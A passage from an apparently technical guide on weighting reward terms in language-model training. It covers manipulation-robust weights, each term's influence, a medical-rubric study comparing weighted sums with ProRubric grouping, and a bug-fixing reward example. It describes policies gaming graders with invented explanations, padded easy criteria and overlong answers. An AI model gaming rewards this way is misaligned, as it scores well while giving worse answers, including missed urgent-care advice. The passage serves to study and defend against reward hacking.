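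A developer who can only guess at how costly each term is to game may still improve some weights. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* tests costs taken from survey questions instead of payments. For seven behaviours, the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5, but the survey answers ranged only from 3.8 to 5.9. Even so, using the survey costs for the income formula lowered its predicted error under full disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 that measured costs would give. The survey costs didn't help the intelligence formula.

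### Why weights should shrink before anyone games them

Waiting for gaming to appear and then adjusting the weights, as many developers prefer to do, can work much less well than anticipating it. In a simulation, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly refitted a formula to behaviour that the previous formula had distorted. The weight on the easiest behaviour to game went from 3.01 to −0.02 and back, because each new formula removed the incentive that had made the old weight look wrong. After 1,000 rounds, the average squared error was still above 1,000, compared with 7 for weights that anticipated the response.

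Theory explains why the best weight is lower than the one that fits the data. Frankel and Kartik, whose work includes *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), showed that behaviour is a less reliable sign of true quality when people differ in their ability to game. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract it, but when the amount varies, a high score may reflect either quality or skill at gaming.

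Suppose a person's score is their true quality plus w times their gaming ability. Both vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, and the decision is w times the score. The average squared error is then:

(1 − w)² + w⁴

A weight of 1 would be perfect without gaming, but with gaming it gives an error of 1. If repeated refitting converges, it reaches a weight of 0.68, which is the best fit to the data produced under that weight, and the error is 0.32. Committing in advance to a weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29, because lowering the weight also reduces gaming, which refitting treats as fixed.

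Ball extended this theory to scores that combine several features, where people differ in how much they can game each one, and studied how to weight the features. Training involves only one policy, but the same muddling can occur because an exploit may work on some responses and not others. A developer who fits weights to gold scores from the last run should probably set the weights on gameable terms somewhat lower than the fit suggests.

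### A written weight is not the actual influence

Weights mislead if the terms' scores vary by different amounts. A term that gives nearly every response the same score has little effect on training, whatever its weight. Its share of influence over which responses to a prompt score highest is:

influenceₖ = wₖ · covariance(rₖ, R) / variance(R)

The covariance and variance are computed across responses to the same prompt, and the shares add up to 1. If the terms are uncorrelated, each term's share is proportional to the square of the product of its weight and its standard deviation. The table applies this to the bug-fixing reward introduced at the start, with invented standard deviations.

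| Term | Weight | Standard deviation | Influence on bugs that some responses fix | Influence on bugs that none fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test program | 1 | 0.40 | 65% | 0% |
| Explains the cause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% | 71% |
| Reward model | 1 | 0.15 | 9% | 26% |
| Length penalty | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1% | 3% |

The reward model has twice the weight of the rubric criterion but about a third of its influence. On the hardest bugs, the rubric criterion mostly determines which responses training reinforces, and an invented explanation satisfies it.

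How easily a term rises also matters. For the ideal policy that Zhang and colleagues describe, a small amount of optimisation raises the average of term k by about covariance(rₖ, R)/β. For a yes/no criterion that is uncorrelated with the others and that a share p of responses already meet, this increase is wₖ·p·(1 − p)/β. With equal weights, a criterion for including a reminder to drink water, which half of the responses meet, rises about five times as fast as a criterion for deciding correctly about urgent care, which only 5% meet.

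Dividing each term by its standard deviation makes its influence match its weight at the start of training, but it also magnifies small differences that are mostly noise. The standard deviations change as the policy learns. When every response meets a criterion, that criterion no longer has any influence, and the remaining terms account for its share. A developer should therefore recalculate each term's share of influence during training.

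### Easy criteria that make up for critical ones

In a weighted sum, a response can miss the most important criterion and recover the points from easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how much harm this does by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with GRPO. It then scored the policy on HealthBench's example-specific criteria and, separately, on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used. The second score, which the paper calls appropriateness, covers questions such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

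A policy trained on the weighted sum gained 5.5 points on the rubric score and lost 28.1 on appropriateness. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The edits to untrained answers had already shown the problem. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run this test on any rubric before training, using only the training judge and some edited answers.

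The researchers then kept the criteria but changed how the reward combined them. One version sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Their own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to rewrite each rubric as two to five such groups, based on the stages of a medical consultation. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something like delay urgent care. The table shows averages over three seeds.

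| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge scores the whole checklist at once | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers helped. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. The improvement therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule.

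Grouping works because it reduces how much reward a policy gains from meeting an easy criterion. Suppose a group contains an urgent-care decision that the policy gets right 5% of the time, a question about symptoms it asks 50% of the time, and a reminder to drink water it gives 20% of the time. If the three are independent and have equal weight, always giving the reminder raises a weighted average by 0.27. With grouping, it raises the chance of meeting all three only from 0.5% to 2.5%, a gain of 0.02. The features that Kim and Seo multiplied together limited each other in much the same way.

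The same example shows the drawback of grouping criteria. If eight responses each have a 0.5% chance of earning the group's credit, all eight get nothing 96% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. In the study, merging every criterion into one group gave identical rewards to all responses on about two-thirds of prompts. Grader errors also accumulate within a group. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, a response that meets all eight criteria in a group still fails about a third of the time. Small groups with one critical criterion each are therefore safer than large ones.

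Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness 17 points below the starting policy's. Credit still adds up across groups, so long answers still score higher, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the starting policy's. Fine-tuning the model on existing responses, without a reward, gave 66.3 on appropriateness and a similar rubric score, although it lowered results on medical and science exams. For this task, relying less on the rubric reward might work better than perfecting it.

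Results also varied by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Language models assigned all of these scores, though judges that saw no rubric also preferred the starting policy's medical answers to those of the policy trained with the weighted sum.

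### A decision table for four terms

The bug-fixing reward shows how these choices fit together. The measurements in this table are invented.

| Term | Old weight | Measured result | Covered by another term? | Decision | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test program | 1 | 95% of new credit is deserved | No | Keep, and repeat the attacks during training | 1 |
| Explains the cause | 0.5 | 60% of new credit is false, because the grader accepts invented causes | No | Repair: show the grader the known cause, and give half credit for admitting that the cause is unclear | 0.5 |
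| Reward model | 1 | Gold gain is 30% of the predicted gain | Partly | Lower the weight | 0.3 |
| Length penalty | 0.5 | The count is exact, but answers get worse below 300 tokens | No | Cap: penalise only tokens beyond 300 | 0.5 |

The reward model's new weight is its old weight times the real share, as in the toy model. The developer doesn't change the test program's weight because the toy model is too crude to justify a 5% correction. The developer also keeps the criterion's weight, assuming that a new pilot run finds little false credit after the repair.

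Here are the rewards for the three responses from the original example.

| Response | Original reward | Only the criterion repaired | Only the reward model's weight lowered | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix, explained | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Broken fix, invented explanation | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Broken fix that admits the cause is unclear | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.34 |

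When no response fixes the bug, repairing only the criterion leaves the invented explanation ahead of the honest response, because the reward model still gives confident answers higher scores. Lowering only the reward model's weight has the same result, because the invented explanation still gets points under the criterion. With all the changes, the honest response scores higher. However, a response can now get 0.25 points on any bug by admitting ignorance, so the next attack on this criterion should use responses that call the cause unclear when it is easy to find.
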